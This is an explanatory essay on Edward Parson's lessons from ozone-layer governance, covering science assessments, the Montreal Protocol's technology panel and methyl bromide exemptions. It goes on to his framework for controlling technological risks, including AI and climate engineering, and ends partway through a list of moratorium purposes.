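# Edward Parson's Lessons from Ozone Governance and Their Use for AI

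## What did Edward Parson learn from the effort to protect the ozone layer?

Edward A. (Ted) Parson is a law professor at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), who studies how governments respond to environmental and technological risks. He became known for his history of the international effort to protect the ozone layer, which he wrote while teaching public policy at Harvard. Much of his later work is about climate policy and climate engineering, which means deliberately intervening in the climate on a large scale, for example by reflecting sunlight. More recently he has worked on artificial intelligence, and he helped lead the AI PULSE project at UCLA's law school.

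In *Protecting the Ozone Layer*, Parson (2003) sought to explain how governments that had argued for a decade about a group of industrial chemicals agreed to limit them in 1987 and later almost abolished them. He credits the 1987 agreement largely to science assessment, an organised process in which experts judge what is known about a risk and write up their conclusions for decision-makers. The chemicals were later almost abolished, he argues, because the treaty's members kept revising it.

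### How CFCs destroy ozone

Ozone is a form of oxygen with three atoms in each molecule instead of the usual two. A layer of it in the stratosphere, about 15 to 35 kilometres up, absorbs most of the sun's harmful ultraviolet radiation. If the layer thins, more of that radiation reaches the ground, where it causes skin cancer and cataracts and damages crops.

Chlorofluorocarbons, or CFCs, are chemicals that manufacturers once used in spray cans, refrigerators, foams and solvents. They do not burn, they are barely toxic and they react with almost nothing, which is why industry liked them. It is also why they do harm. Nothing in the lower atmosphere breaks them down, so over several years air currents carry them up to the stratosphere, where ultraviolet radiation splits them and frees chlorine atoms. Each chlorine atom then goes through a short cycle:

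- Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂ (chlorine takes an oxygen atom from ozone)
- ClO + O → Cl + O₂ (a loose oxygen atom sets the chlorine free again)

The chlorine comes out unchanged, so one atom can destroy many thousands of ozone molecules before some other reaction ties it up.

The loss is much worse over Antarctica because of the cold. According to NOAA (2026), the American ocean and atmosphere agency, a ring of winter wind called the polar vortex traps air cold enough for clouds to form in the stratosphere. Chlorine and bromine react on the cloud particles and turn into forms that destroy ozone quickly once sunlight returns in the southern spring. This creates the ozone hole, a region where the layer thins drastically for a few months each year and then fills in again.

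CFCs stay in the air for decades, so a cut in emissions has its full effect only much later. They also spread through the whole atmosphere, so no country could protect the ozone layer above it by acting alone.

### From hypothesis to treaty

In 1974, the chemists Mario Molina and F. Sherwood Rowland proposed that CFCs would deplete the ozone layer. They based this prediction on laboratory chemistry and simple models; nobody had yet measured a loss. The prediction still turned many American consumers against spray cans, and by the end of the 1970s the United States, Canada, Sweden and Norway had banned CFCs in most sprays. The European Community adopted only a partial cut in sprays and a cap on production capacity that left room for growth.

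Efforts to restrict CFCs further then stalled. The spray bans had dealt with the one large use that was easy to replace, which relieved much of the public pressure. Estimates of the danger also kept changing as laboratories revised their measurements of the reactions involved. The US National Academy of Sciences put the eventual ozone loss at about 7 percent in 1976, more than 16 percent in 1979 and only 2 to 4 percent in 1984. No one could say with authority how far CFC use could fall, either. In *The Technology Assessment Approach to Climate Change*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, Parson points to two studies from 1979. The Rand Corporation concluded that the United States could cut its use by at most 25 percent, at any price, and a committee of the National Academy put the limit at 50 percent. Advocates of deeper cuts lacked the technical knowledge to challenge these limits.

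Parson says this deadlock lasted about ten years. In March 1985 governments signed the Vienna Convention, which committed them to cooperate on research but did not limit any chemicals. Two months later a team from the British Antarctic Survey reported that springtime ozone over its station had dropped steeply since the 1970s.

Negotiations on CFC limits began in December 1986. On September 16, 1987, 24 countries and the European Community signed the Montreal Protocol, which required industrialised members to freeze their CFC use and then halve it by the end of the 1990s. Developing countries got ten extra years to comply. The treaty also restricted trade in CFCs with countries that did not join.

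Chlorine in the stratosphere would have kept rising if the parties had stopped there, but in London in 1990 they agreed to end CFC production by 2000. In Copenhagen in 1992 they brought the date for industrialised countries forward to 1996. Later meetings added more chemicals, and the Kigali Amendment of 2016 extended the treaty to hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), substitutes that do not deplete the ozone layer but warm the climate. Every country has now joined the treaty.

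### What the science assessments changed

Governments did not agree on international limits for ozone-depleting chemicals until 1987, although Molina and Rowland's basic claim was just as available to them in 1980 and many officials believed it. Parson attributes the timing to authoritative assessments of the claim. He argues that assessments changed what policy actors did in a way that the claims alone, "however well known and verified", had not.

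Parson's main example is the 1986 ozone assessment published by the World Meteorological Organization (WMO), NASA and several other agencies. Most earlier assessments were national. American, British and other bodies reported to their own governments at different times and with different headline numbers, so a negotiator who disliked one report could usually cite another. The 1986 assessment drew on about 150 scientists from many countries, including those whose governments opposed controls, so a government that rejected it would also be rejecting its own experts. Its three volumes covered the field so thoroughly that no rival assessment had comparable standing.

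The assessment established beyond dispute that CFCs were building up in the atmosphere, with the amounts of the two main kinds nearly doubling between 1975 and 1985, and that if emissions kept growing, the ozone loss would eventually be large. The effect of holding emissions steady remained uncertain, because other gases that people release partly offset the damage from chlorine, and the cause of the Antarctic hole was unknown. But the findings were enough to discredit the claim that the world could safely let CFC production grow without limit. Once nobody could defend that claim in negotiations, the argument moved on to how tight the limits should be.

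The Ozone Trends Panel, which NASA convened with other agencies and which reported in March 1988, examined whether ozone had already fallen outside Antarctica. The records were poor because a satellite instrument had degraded in orbit and many ground stations had calibration errors. More than a hundred scientists reviewed and corrected the data and found a real decline of roughly 2 to 3 percent over the northern middle latitudes between 1969 and 1986, with larger losses in winter. They also concluded that the evidence strongly implicated man-made chlorine in the Antarctic hole. Governments had agreed six months earlier to halve CFCs on the basis of a prediction. Now that scientists had observed a loss, halving no longer looked adequate. DuPont, the largest producer, announced within days that it would leave the CFC business.

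The plan of Parson's book suggests that the ozone hole mattered most in the move from halving chlorofluorocarbons to eliminating them. His chapter on the negotiations ends in 1987, and the next, on science and assessment from 1986 to 1988, is titled "Eliminating Chlorofluorocarbons". When negotiators met in Montreal, scientists were still debating whether chemistry or unusual air movements had produced the hole, and the aircraft expedition that largely decided the question was still in the field. This timing does not quite fit the popular account, told in *NASA Confirms* (Cassella, 2026), that the world agreed the treaty because scientists found the hole in 1985 and realised that people were to blame. The hole surely alarmed the public before the treaty, but nobody can measure how much that alarm helped.

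Parson's own thesis faces a similar difficulty. The assessment coincided with other changes in 1986. The main American industry lobby accepted the idea of some international limit, and a lawsuit by an environmental group had put the US government under pressure to decide on further controls. With a single case, there is no way to test what would have happened without one of these factors. The thesis explains why certain arguments vanished from the debate better than it explains why a particular government changed its mind in a particular month.

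### Rival explanations

The political scientist Peter Haas gives the central role to the scientists themselves, as an "epistemic community", a network of experts who share values and policy goals as well as an understanding of the science. He says in *We Solved the Ozone Hole Problem 40 Years Ago*, a retrospective from the Geneva science-diplomacy foundation GESDA, that such people are already involved in both science and policy, whereas experts appointed by governments tend to offer the advice that policymakers want. The ozone case gives Haas considerable support, since atmospheric scientists with close ties to American agencies pressed for controls throughout. But the network also existed during the ten years of deadlock, so its presence alone cannot explain why the deadlock ended. Parson's account explains this better, because the 1986 assessment was new. The two accounts are close in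 practice, as members of Haas's network organised and wrote much of that assessment.

In *Ozone Diplomacy* (1991), Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator, credits science but emphasizes bargaining, including American leadership, the persistence of Mostafa Tolba, who ran the UN Environment Programme, and informal workshops where delegates worked through the evidence before they had to defend positions. The strongest evidence for this emphasis is the 50 percent figure, since no assessment pointed to a cut of that size. It was a negotiated compromise between the United States, which had sought an eventual cut of about 95 percent, and the European Community, which had sought little more than a freeze.

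In *Environment and Statecraft* (2003), the economist Scott Barrett asks why countries joined the treaty and stayed in it when each could have left the effort to others. His answer is that the treaty changed their incentives. Restrictions on trade with non-members penalized countries that stayed out, and funding helped developing countries afford to join. The membership record supports him. China and India joined only after the parties agreed in 1990 to set up a fund, which had reached four billion dollars by 2019, according to GESDA. Frank Biermann, a governance scholar whom GESDA also interviewed, calls the fund the carrot and the trade restrictions the stick, and says it remains unclear which was more effective. Neither incentive explains much about the negotiations of 1986 and 1987, when the countries that had to agree were a few rich producers.

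These accounts answer partly different questions, and together they explain most of the evidence. Parson and Haas explain why limits became hard to refuse, Benedick explains the terms of the bargain, and Barrett explains how it spread to the rest of the world. Parson's explanation does conflict with the simplest one, that ozone was an easy problem. Most of GESDA's experts lean toward that view, citing clear science, few producers and readily available substitutes. Parson rejects it in Issues in Science and Technology, where he denies that the issue had "uniquely benign characteristics" and offers the decade of deadlock as proof. He has a point about hindsight, since the substitutes did not seem readily available to the experts of 1979. But a problem that is hard to start on can still be easy to finish, and having few producers was an advantage whatever people believed at the time.

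### Why Parson calls the regime adaptive

Parson credits the protection of the ozone layer to how quickly the parties changed the 1987 controls and to the innovation that followed. He is firm that the original controls did not save the ozone layer, a point that popular accounts may miss more often than any other part of his argument.

The Protocol made such changes routine by requiring the parties to review their controls at least every four years from 1990, and to convene expert panels before each review to report on what had changed. There were initially four panels, on atmospheric science, the effects of ozone loss, technology and economics. Their organisers set them up hastily in late 1988, when pressure to tighten the treaty was already strong. Parson thinks the haste helped, because it let the panels choose their own members and write their reports with little political oversight. The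 technology and economics panels soon merged into the Technology and Economic Assessment Panel (TEAP), which drew on experts from the companies that used the chemicals.

The parties could then act on what they read without negotiating a new treaty. They could cut a listed chemical faster by adopting an "adjustment", which binds every member without fresh ratification. Only adding a new chemical required an amendment, which each country had to ratify. This difference matters because ratification can take years and a reluctant government can refuse.

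So the process reinforced itself. After a review, the parties tightened the limits and firms looked for substitutes. The next panel reported that deeper cuts were feasible, and the parties tightened the limits again. Parson calculates that worldwide use of the chemicals fell by nearly 95 percent within ten years, further and faster than even the boldest forecasts.

The cycle continues, though not always smoothly. At their meeting in Kigali in November 2026, the parties considered a gap between the emissions of HFC-23 that countries report and the amount that scientists measure in the air. HFC-23 is a very potent greenhouse gas. According to the Ozone Secretariat, the treaty's administrative office, the parties asked the science panel for further analysis. They failed to agree on arrangements for new monitoring stations in regions that have few.

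### The ozone layer in 2026

The ozone layer is slowly recovering. In its 2022 assessment, the science panel expected ozone to return to its 1980 level by about 2040 over most of the world, by 2045 over the Arctic and by around 2066 over the Antarctic if current policies stay in place, according to WMO's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend*. The executive summary of the next assessment is on NOAA's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026) page, and the full report is due at the end of the year.

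A single season's ozone hole is a poor guide to the ozone layer's recovery. WMO (2026) ranked the 2025 Antarctic hole as the fourth or fifth weakest since 1992. The 2026 hole was the seventh largest in 48 years of monitoring, covering 10.5 million square miles at its peak on September 18. NOAA attributes the difference to weather, especially an unusually strong polar vortex, and reports that the 2026 hole would have been one to two million square miles larger if chlorine and bromine had been at their 2000 levels. WMO estimates that these chemicals have fallen by roughly a third over Antarctica since they peaked around 2000, measured against their level before the hole appeared. That seems to mean they have come a third of the way back to that level.

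Full recovery may take longer than expected. Cassella, drawing on NASA, reports that the hole could recover by the 2070s. One concern is the Protocol's exemption for ozone-depleting substances that factories use as feedstock, the raw material for other chemicals. Governments granted it on the assumption that only 0.5 percent of the feedstock would escape and that production would decline, but Reimann, Western and colleagues (2026) dispute this. Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026) reports research suggesting that rising feedstock emissions, together with space debris, could delay recovery by up to a decade.

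## Why did industry experts help to replace ozone-depleting chemicals?

Each time the members of the Montreal Protocol tightened its limits, they relied on a panel of experts to tell them how much further they could cut ozone-depleting chemicals. Many of those experts worked for companies that would have to make the cuts. In his 2002 article in Issues in Science and Technology, Parson tries to explain why the companies let their employees help.

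Regulators can rarely judge for themselves how soon a refrigerator maker could do without CFCs. The industry's leading engineers can, but their time is among a company's most valuable assets, and a company has little reason to lend its experts to a government that will use their advice to restrict it. So most companies don't offer their help. When an issue becomes too prominent to ignore, Parson says, companies usually either give advice too vague to use or defend their existing products by arguing that any change would be costly, futile or just as harmful.

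### The failed studies of 1979

Parson's examples of failure are two 1979 studies, in which teams from Rand and the National Academy concluded that American CFC use could be cut by at most 25 and 50 percent, respectively. Both teams surveyed and interviewed companies, and a few industry experts took part in the Academy's study. Expert opinion varied widely at the time, but both teams ended up supporting the industry's position.

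According to the law professor Robert Rabin's *EPA Regulation of Chlorofluorocarbons* (1981), Rand concluded that, with the technology of the day, technical standards could do nothing about car air conditioners or building insulation, two of the most important uses. Rand expected CFC use to keep growing, though more slowly, even if the government adopted every feasible standard. Parson dates the study to 1979, though Rand published its report in June 1980. A second Rand team, Mooz, Dole and colleagues, examined about 100 methods of reducing emissions in *Technical Options for Reducing Chlorofluorocarbon Emissions* (1982) and found nine that seemed workable without serious economic effects nationwide.

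By 2002, according to Parson, the ozone regime had reduced ozone-depleting chemicals by 95 percent in 15 years. This figure isn't comparable to the American studies' 25 and 50 percent, which were estimates of how much one country could cut CFCs after it had already banned most CFC sprays, the easiest use to cut. The 95 percent covers many chemicals and the whole world, including countries where sprays were still easy to cut.

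A better comparison is with what the treaty's technology panel thought possible in 1989. UNEP's *Draft Synthesis Report* (1989), a summary that the UN Environment Programme prepared for governments, gives the panel's estimate that use of the five CFCs in the treaty could fall by 95 to 98 percent by 2000. This figure is also worldwide and includes sprays, but it is at least the same kind of judgment, made only ten years later. The panel expected the remaining demand to come mostly from cars and other equipment already in service. It thought foam makers, including makers of insulation, could nearly stop using CFCs by 1995.

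Rand's analysts described the existing technology at a time when companies had little reason to develop anything better, so they were not necessarily careless. The sociologist Brian Gareau writes in *A critical review of the successful CFC phase-out* (2010) that DuPont and the British company ICI, both major CFC producers, stopped their research on alternatives in 1981.

### How the technology panel worked

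When the panel that became TEAP started work in late 1988, industrialised countries had just promised to halve their CFC use. The United States had already stopped using CFCs in spray cans, so its cuts would have to come from refrigeration, foams and solvents. Many people were also calling for tighter limits. Companies that used CFCs therefore needed alternatives quickly, and Parson considers this the main reason they sent their experts to the panel.

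The organisers decided early that private companies had most of the knowledge they needed, and they arranged the work to suit the people who had it. UNEP records that 110 experts from 22 countries prepared the first report. They worked in five groups, on refrigeration and air conditioning; foams; solvents; aerosols and other minor uses; and halons, the bromine compounds in some fire extinguishers. An engineer who cleaned circuit boards with CFCs could therefore spend the time looking for alternatives alongside engineers from other companies with the same problem. The solvents group found no single replacement for the CFC used in this cleaning, but it found many partial ones, such as washing with water, using solvents made from plant oils, and changing the manufacturing process so that the boards needed no cleaning.

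Competitors can break antitrust law by meeting to discuss their technology, so the groups had legal protection. Parson says meeting this way gave each group more problem-solving capacity than even the largest company had alone.

Most members came from companies that used the chemicals, and others came from trade associations, governments, universities and campaign groups. Negotiators at first excluded CFC producers because of their long record of obstruction, but admitted them in 1990, after the first assessment. In Gareau's slightly different account, the ban applied only to the main panel, and producers could join the committees beneath it. He may be describing the later arrangement.

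Even with the producers kept out, a member might exaggerate the merits of a product that their own company sold. The organisers dealt with this by choosing people whose expertise overlapped but whose interests differed. Companies selling alternatives wanted a fast transition, while the users who would pay for it did not want it to go too fast. If one member promoted a solvent, another knew enough to challenge the claim and had a reason to do so.

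The panel's reports then went to governments without the line-by-line political approval that many international reports require. According to Parson, governments seldom disputed the panel's conclusions, and when they did, they were about as likely to call the panel too timid as too bold.

Experts and their employers also had reasons to keep taking part. They learned which uses would be hardest to convert and where new markets might open, and the experts earned the respect of peers at rival firms. Many then urged others in their industry to switch. Parson concludes that technology assessments can change what they assess far more than science assessments can. A report on atmospheric chemistry doesn't change the chemistry, but engineers who meet to estimate how far an industry can cut its CFC use may find a new way to cut it.

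### In what sense the treaty forced technology

Technology-forcing means setting a legal requirement that existing technology cannot easily meet, so that firms develop technology that can. The 1987 limits were only loosely technology-forcing, because companies could make some of the cuts cheaply by wasting less CFC and recycling more. The limits they expected next put more pressure on them. According to Parson, companies' reductions stayed consistently ahead of what the law required.

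The review of 1989 and 1990 is an example of this feedback. The panel's estimate of 95 to 98 percent assumed that two families of substitutes, HCFCs and HFCs, would prove safe and reach the market. Final toxicity results were at least two years away, but several large chemical companies had already begun building plants to make the substitutes. A year later, the London agreement to end CFC production gave companies a stronger reason to finish the work.

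The panel could also be too cautious. In 1989 it knew of no chemical that could fully replace halons, and it estimated that careful management could cut their use by 50 to 60 percent by 1997. Gareau, drawing on Parson's book, reports that halon production had been phased out by 1993, before production of any CFC. Substitutes were still not fully commercial, but users had stopped releasing halons unnecessarily and were using the large existing stocks.

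*Induced Innovation and International Environmental Agreements* (Dugoua, 2023) is the first quantitative test of whether the treaty led to new technology. Dugoua listed 14 molecules that experts considered the best candidates to replace CFCs, counted how often American patents and scientific articles mentioned them, and compared them with industrial chemicals that had similar uses but no connection to ozone. Relative to the comparison group, patents on the substitutes rose by about 400 percent after 1987 and articles by about 500 percent. A second statistical method gave smaller increases of 135 and 180 percent. The size of the effect is therefore uncertain, but both methods suggest it was large.

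The patent counts are good evidence that regulation led to innovation. They are much weaker evidence of TEAP's effect, because the panel began work only about a year after governments signed the treaty, so the counts cannot separate the effect of its meetings from the effect of the treaty's limits. Parson relies mainly on the history of the panel's work and the accuracy of its forecasts to show what it contributed.

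### Parson's three conditions

TEAP took on many tasks and did some better than others. From this record Parson derives three conditions for success:

- **The problem must be hard but focused.** It has to be too difficult for one company to solve alone, yet narrow enough that the organisers can tell whose expertise they need.
- **Members must have overlapping expertise and diverging interests.** They can then recognise one another's weak claims and have a motive to expose them.
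- **Companies must have a strong private interest in the work, but not too strong a rivalry over its results.** They need a reason to take part, and they must not expect the findings to make or break a particular firm.

These conditions conflict with each other. Specialists in closely related fields are good at catching exaggeration, while a more varied group can solve a wider range of problems. Some rivalry keeps members honest, but too much makes them secretive. Parson gives no way to measure how much is too much, so the conditions are more useful for explaining a failure than for predicting one.

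Parson describes how TEAP's weaker efforts went wrong. When companies believed they could block further controls, they sent few serious people, and the reports were technically poor. Members also held back information when they expected a panel's judgment to bring large gains or losses to particular firms.

### Did DuPont expect to profit?

Gareau gives a less flattering explanation of industry's cooperation, in which DuPont accepted regulation because it expected to win the market that regulation would create. He calls the treaty a "best-case scenario" for the largest CFC producers, which could afford to develop substitutes when smaller rivals could not. The three smallest American producers had sold their businesses by 1989. He reports that HCFCs brought returns up to ten times those on CFCs, and DuPont was among the first to patent ways of making them.

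Parson doubts that profit explains DuPont's decision. Even in the early 1990s, some substitutes cost more and worked less well than CFCs, and nobody could be sure how the markets for substitutes would develop. But he accepts that these markets could plausibly have suited the largest and most technically advanced producers better than the CFC market did.

Dugoua also found evidence against a stronger version of the profit story, that companies already had good substitutes in 1987 and were keeping them secret. We would expect companies with hidden inventions to patent them as soon as the treaty made them valuable, before a competitor did. Instead, patents rose gradually, and the increase became statistically clear only in 1989. Chemists had known of the molecules for decades, but companies still had to learn how toxic they were, how they behaved in use and how to adapt equipment to them. Dialogue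 Earth's *Technology was the key factor in saving the ozone layer* argues that progress on alternatives began long before the treaty and made it easier to agree. That may be true of the early research, but it does not show that the substitutes were ready.

The weaker version of the profit explanation is probably right, and it is compatible with Parson's account. A substitute that costs more than CFCs will not sell widely while CFCs are legal, so any profit DuPont expected depended on regulation. The two explanations also concern different companies. DuPont's hope of profit helps to explain why producers stopped fighting the limits, but TEAP at first drew its experts from companies that used CFCs and would have to pay for the substitutes. Gareau's argument does show that the ozone case had an unusual advantage, because the companies with the most to lose could also sell the replacement.

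### Methyl bromide

Methyl bromide lacked this advantage. Farmers inject this ozone-depleting gas into soil to kill pests before planting. In 1991 the United States accounted for almost 40 percent of world use, and about half of its share went on Florida tomatoes and California strawberries. Cutting methyl bromide use was one of the quickest ways left to reduce ozone loss. According to UNEP, TEAP added a committee on the chemical in 1993.

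In Gareau's account, the committee included methyl bromide producers from the start, and they had no alternatives to sell. Manufacturers and many users fought to have its 1994 report conclude that no alternatives existed, then attacked the report when it came out. The next year, most members thought a 50 percent cut by 2001 was feasible. Some others thought the world could eliminate the chemical by then, and some thought it could cut it by only a few percent. Parson's book reports that the organisers now faced the obstruction they had expected from CFC producers in 1989 but had never encountered after those producers joined.

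All this fits Parson's conditions well. Companies that hoped to block controls had little reason to help, and none of the producers made substitutes, which would have given them a commercial interest in change. But Parson knew the early part of this history when he wrote the conditions, so the case is not an independent test of them.

Later events fit this explanation less well, because the committee did eventually reach a clear judgment. In 1997 governments agreed that industrialised countries would stop using methyl bromide by 2005, and in 1998 the committee reported that alternatives existed for 95 percent of uses and that no crop needed the chemical. American growers still got large exemptions. To keep using CFCs after the phase-out, a country had to show that the use was critical for health, safety or the functioning of society, whereas for methyl bromide a government had only to find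 that going without it would cause "a significant market disruption". The United States relied on economic studies that the California Strawberry Commission had helped to fund. In 2003 its delegation warned at a meeting that refusing the exemptions could shatter American support for the treaty.

The parties allowed almost 10,000 tonnes of methyl bromide for American strawberries and tomatoes in 2005, about 40 percent of what the country had used for all purposes in 1991. By 2009 the United States held more than 90 percent of the world's exemptions. Gareau (2015), in *Lessons from the Montreal Protocol delay in phasing out methyl bromide*, blames the delay on putting profit and politics before precaution. The exemption rule seems to have mattered at least as much as the quality of the expert advice. It let growers keep using the chemical even after the experts had found alternatives, which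 weakened the threat that had brought CFC users to TEAP.

### The proposal to copy TEAP for climate change

Parson wrote his 2002 article to propose the same method for climate change. Governments already had an expert body, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC). Parson thought its reports on atmospheric science were excellent, but he called its work on cutting emissions "broad, diffuse, and technically uneven". The people who wrote it came mostly from universities, research institutes, governments and campaign groups, and hardly any came from industry. They organised their chapters around general themes, whereas a company would want to know how to cut emissions from a particular process. Government representatives then negotiated the summaries line by line.

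Parson accepted that these procedures serve peer review, transparency and democratic accountability. TEAP gave up some of that to get candid advice from industry, and the methyl bromide case shows why outsiders might worry about this trade-off.

No panel could assess every source of greenhouse gases in useful detail, so Parson proposed dividing the problem and starting with the most promising parts. His candidates included energy use in steel and paper making, fuel efficiency in cars, household appliances, carbon capture, and industrial gases such as HFCs. He left out gas turbines and solar cells because companies would keep their best ideas to themselves when a more efficient design could give one of them a decisive advantage. Expert groups would work confidentially and publish their own reports, probably outside the IPCC but with some official standing.

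Parson acknowledged an obvious weakness in the proposal. Companies had taken part in TEAP because they feared regulation, but in 2002 most industrialised countries still charged nothing for emitting greenhouse gases. He hoped that a price of a few dollars per ton of carbon, or a credible threat of one, would be enough to start the process, and that other countries could begin without waiting for the United States.

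The political scientist David Victor and the legal scholar Charles Sabel argue in *Fixing the Climate* (2022) that the climate treaties relied on diplomacy and consensus instead, according to a review of the book in Foreword Reviews. Industry experts did not help to solve problems as they had for ozone, and companies that lagged behind faced no penalty. Sabel and Victor take the Montreal Protocol as a model in which governments and companies try out technologies together and spread what works. In *Fixing the Climate with Experimentalist Governance*, Annicchiarico, Baratta and colleagues (2023) present this as an attempt to go beyond the 2015 Paris Agreement, which Sabel and Victor believe has failed to meet its goals.

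One item on Parson's list, HFCs, did get the treatment he wanted when the Kigali Amendment added them to the Montreal Protocol and so brought them within TEAP's remit. Solar cells, which he left off the list, have since become far cheaper through subsidies and fierce competition. This supports his view that they did not need a joint panel, but also suggests some of the largest gains came from outside his method.

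In *We need political not technological innovation*, the political theorist Alyssa Battistoni objects to using the ozone model for climate at all. CFC production was worth about $2.2 billion in 1987, while the oil and gas industry took in about $2.5 trillion in 2019, and CFC makers had more profitable products to move to. Battistoni is criticising Sabel and Victor. Parson's proposal is more modest, since he doubted that governments could simply eliminate the activities that cause climate change as they had eliminated CFCs. But the objection also applies to him, because his panels depend on companies believing that regulation is coming, and the oil and gas industry has far more power to prevent it than CFC makers had.

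## How does Parson's thinking about technological risk extend to AI?

Parson designed his 2002 climate proposal for industries whose emissions scientists could already measure, but new technologies often arrive before anyone knows what harm they might do. In *Social Control of Technological Risks* (Parson, 2016), he reviews several decades of environmental and safety risks to work out why governments controlled some better than others, and he lists AI among the hard cases.

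### The knowledge-control dilemma

According to Parson, controlling a risk requires meeting what he calls knowledge conditions and control conditions. To meet the knowledge conditions, someone has to know what the harm is and which activities cause it, or nobody can tell which intervention would help. To meet the control conditions, society must have the technical skill, administrative capacity, legal authority and political support to intervene.

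David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology, argued in 1980 that societies can rarely understand a technology's effects and control it at the same time. The effects of a young technology are unclear because they depend on products and habits that don't exist yet. By the time the effects are clear, companies and users depend on the technology and resist attempts to limit it.

Parson also discusses a related argument about fisheries by Donald Ludwig and colleagues. When nobody knows how large a catch is sustainable, political pressure favours optimistic estimates, so people overfish even where laws exist to stop them. The conflicting ozone reports from before 1986 similarly left room to delay action.

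People have cleaned up car exhaust, so the dilemma cannot be absolute. Parson therefore treats it as a real tension that is stronger in some cases than others, and he tries to identify what weakens it.

### Risks that governments have managed well

Most of the regulatory successes involve new technologies that do harm in familiar ways. A redesigned car engine still burns fuel and emits known pollutants, so regulators can measure the exhaust without understanding the engine. Regulators often lose the first political fights, but as the number of cars grows, the harm becomes harder to dismiss, and engineers show that cleaner cars are affordable. On this point, Parson cites his ozone book's history of how alternatives to CFCs improved. He admits that regulation usually arrives late, which counts as success only if nature can recover from the damage done in the meantime.

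Nuclear power and civil aviation succeeded for a different reason. These systems are too complex to calculate every way they could fail, and the worst accidents are too rare to learn much from. But technically competent organisations run them, and almost everyone agrees that the risks need strict control. Engineers could therefore add layers of backup without knowing which failures would occur. Parson calls this embedded precaution. As evidence, he compares Chernobyl, where he counts about 35 early deaths and 4,000 projected deaths from cancer, with the 13,200 deaths that pollution from American coal power caused in 2010 alone. He acknowledges that estimates for Chernobyl vary widely and that a few decades may be too short to judge very rare disasters. He also regards nuclear waste and the diversion of nuclear material to weapons as unsolved problems.

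Parson also counts as successes, more tentatively, cases in which some scientists feared that an experiment could cause a catastrophe. In the early 1970s, biologists worried about recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms. Later, a few experts worried that new particle colliders could destroy the Earth. Nobody could reliably estimate the probability of either disaster. But research depends heavily on public funding, and the scientists involved formed small, closely connected groups, so the work could be held back while experts assessed it. The research then went ahead without disaster. Parson allows that the assessments may have been little more than a ritual, and that humanity may simply have been lucky.

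### Risks that have been harder to manage

Parson counts ozone depletion as a hard case because the way CFCs cause harm was new to science. The chemicals had been in use for decades, and everyone had thought they were harmless. Acid rain, smog from car exhaust and the build-up of pesticides in animals followed the same pattern. When scientists propose a new mechanism, other scientists have honest doubts, and companies with products at stake add their own. Regulators may also lack the legal powers to respond. Parson concludes that a newly discovered mechanism of harm predicts delay better than a new technology does.

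This supports his view that ozone was never an easy problem. But the proposed mechanism was physical, so scientists could test the reactions in a laboratory, measure CFCs in the air and eventually observe the ozone loss. People's behaviour affected how much CFC they released, but not what the chlorine did afterwards.

Climate change fits this scheme badly. Parson leaves it out of the group because scientists have known its basic mechanism for more than a century, but that knowledge should have made it easier to control. He blames the continuing scientific controversy mainly on material and ideological interests that oppose regulation. That is plausible, but it means that when opposition is strong enough, how well a risk is understood is a poor guide to how hard it will be to control.

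Other risks are hard to manage because they depend on how people respond to a technology. Smartphones are dangerous on the road because drivers use them while driving. If parents could choose genetic enhancements for their children, they might end up in a competition that few of them wanted. To foresee such harms, experts have to predict human behaviour as well as physical effects. The harms are also hard to control, because banning the technology would block its good uses, and policing how people use it is difficult and can intrude on their freedom.

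Parson groups AI with synthetic biology, nanotechnology, cloning and climate engineering as weakly defined technologies. In each case, the public and politicians use one name for many different activities and argue about the name. A law that targets the name may restrict harmless work and miss dangerous work. Researchers may also evade it easily, as they did with early attempts to ban cloning and stem-cell research. Parson suggests that these technologies may just be extreme examples of risks that depend on human behaviour. He says little else about AI in the article, but the classification implies that the knowledge and control conditions for AI are poor.

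### Parson's remedies and their costs

Parson expects hard cases to become more common, partly because AI and genetics are creating abilities that people could use in many ways. If waiting for better knowledge means suffering serious harm, he thinks governments have to change both how they assess risks and how they control them.

Parson wants some assessments to be more speculative. Scientists normally take a claim seriously only after it has passed standard tests. He would let assessors start earlier, with questions such as "how might people want to use this capability", and keep their answers disciplined by stating the uncertainties openly, in numbers if possible. He doesn't explain how to do this. Such an assessment would also differ from the 1986 ozone assessment, which had authority because it covered an established science thoroughly.

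Parson also wants governments to be more willing to impose controls before they know exactly which ones they need. They might intervene early in a technology's development, restrict some lines of research or forbid particular uses in advance. His example is gene-editing kits, which companies had begun to sell for about $200. If thousands of hobbyists can design microbes at home, a government can either limit the spread of dangerous abilities at an earlier stage or hope that no harm results.

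Controls adopted this early will often be wrong, so officials must be able to tighten them, loosen them or change what they cover. Parson would give more of these decisions to expert bodies, including some say over which technologies and uses the rules apply to. The Montreal Protocol also has adjustable controls, though he doesn't mention it when he makes this proposal. His plan would give experts more power than the treaty gives its expert panel, TEAP, which only advises.

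Parson acknowledges that his proposal has drawbacks. Companies would need a way to challenge decisions, and it would be harder to hold decision-makers accountable. Some power would move from democratic institutions to technical experts, a shift he calls "real, albeit incremental". The proposal would also break with the presumption that research may proceed unless there is a compelling reason to stop it. He defends the proposal as a middle way between regulation that looks increasingly ineffective and the broad bans that some people wanted for AI and the life sciences.

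The history of methyl bromide suggests another drawback of rules that officials can loosen. Companies will lobby for looser rules, and expert bodies with members from industry may not resist that lobbying much better than governments do.

### Climate engineering as a test case

Of Parson's work, his writing on climate engineering comes closest to connecting ozone and AI. Like CFCs, climate engineering acts on the atmosphere through physical processes that scientists can study, and some methods might damage the ozone layer. But the danger also depends on who uses it and why, which makes it more like AI. In the 2016 article, Parson uses it as an example of both risks that depend on behaviour and weakly defined technologies.

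Spraying reflective droplets into the upper atmosphere might cool the Earth within about a year. Herzog and Parson (2016) write in *Moratoria for Global Governance and Contested Technology* that methods that reflect sunlight could cost hundreds or thousands of times less than achieving the same cooling by cutting emissions. At that price, a dozen or so countries could each act alone. Governments might also rely on these methods and neglect emission cuts. If they relied on them for decades and then stopped, several degrees of suppressed warming could return within months.

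Scientists need experiments to understand these risks. Some critics fear that any experiment large enough to be informative would create groups with an interest in going further, which is Collingridge's dilemma again. Many people have proposed a moratorium, or temporary ban, as a solution. Herzog and Parson found 18 such proposals, most of which included no explanation of what the ban would achieve or how.

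To fill this gap they studied 12 earlier moratoria, on subjects that included nuclear testing, commercial whaling and recombinant DNA, and identified three purposes:

- **Managing a risk.** Work stops while experts assess the danger and develop safeguards.
- **Marking a conflict of principle.** The ban is a landmark in a dispute over whether an activity is acceptable at all.
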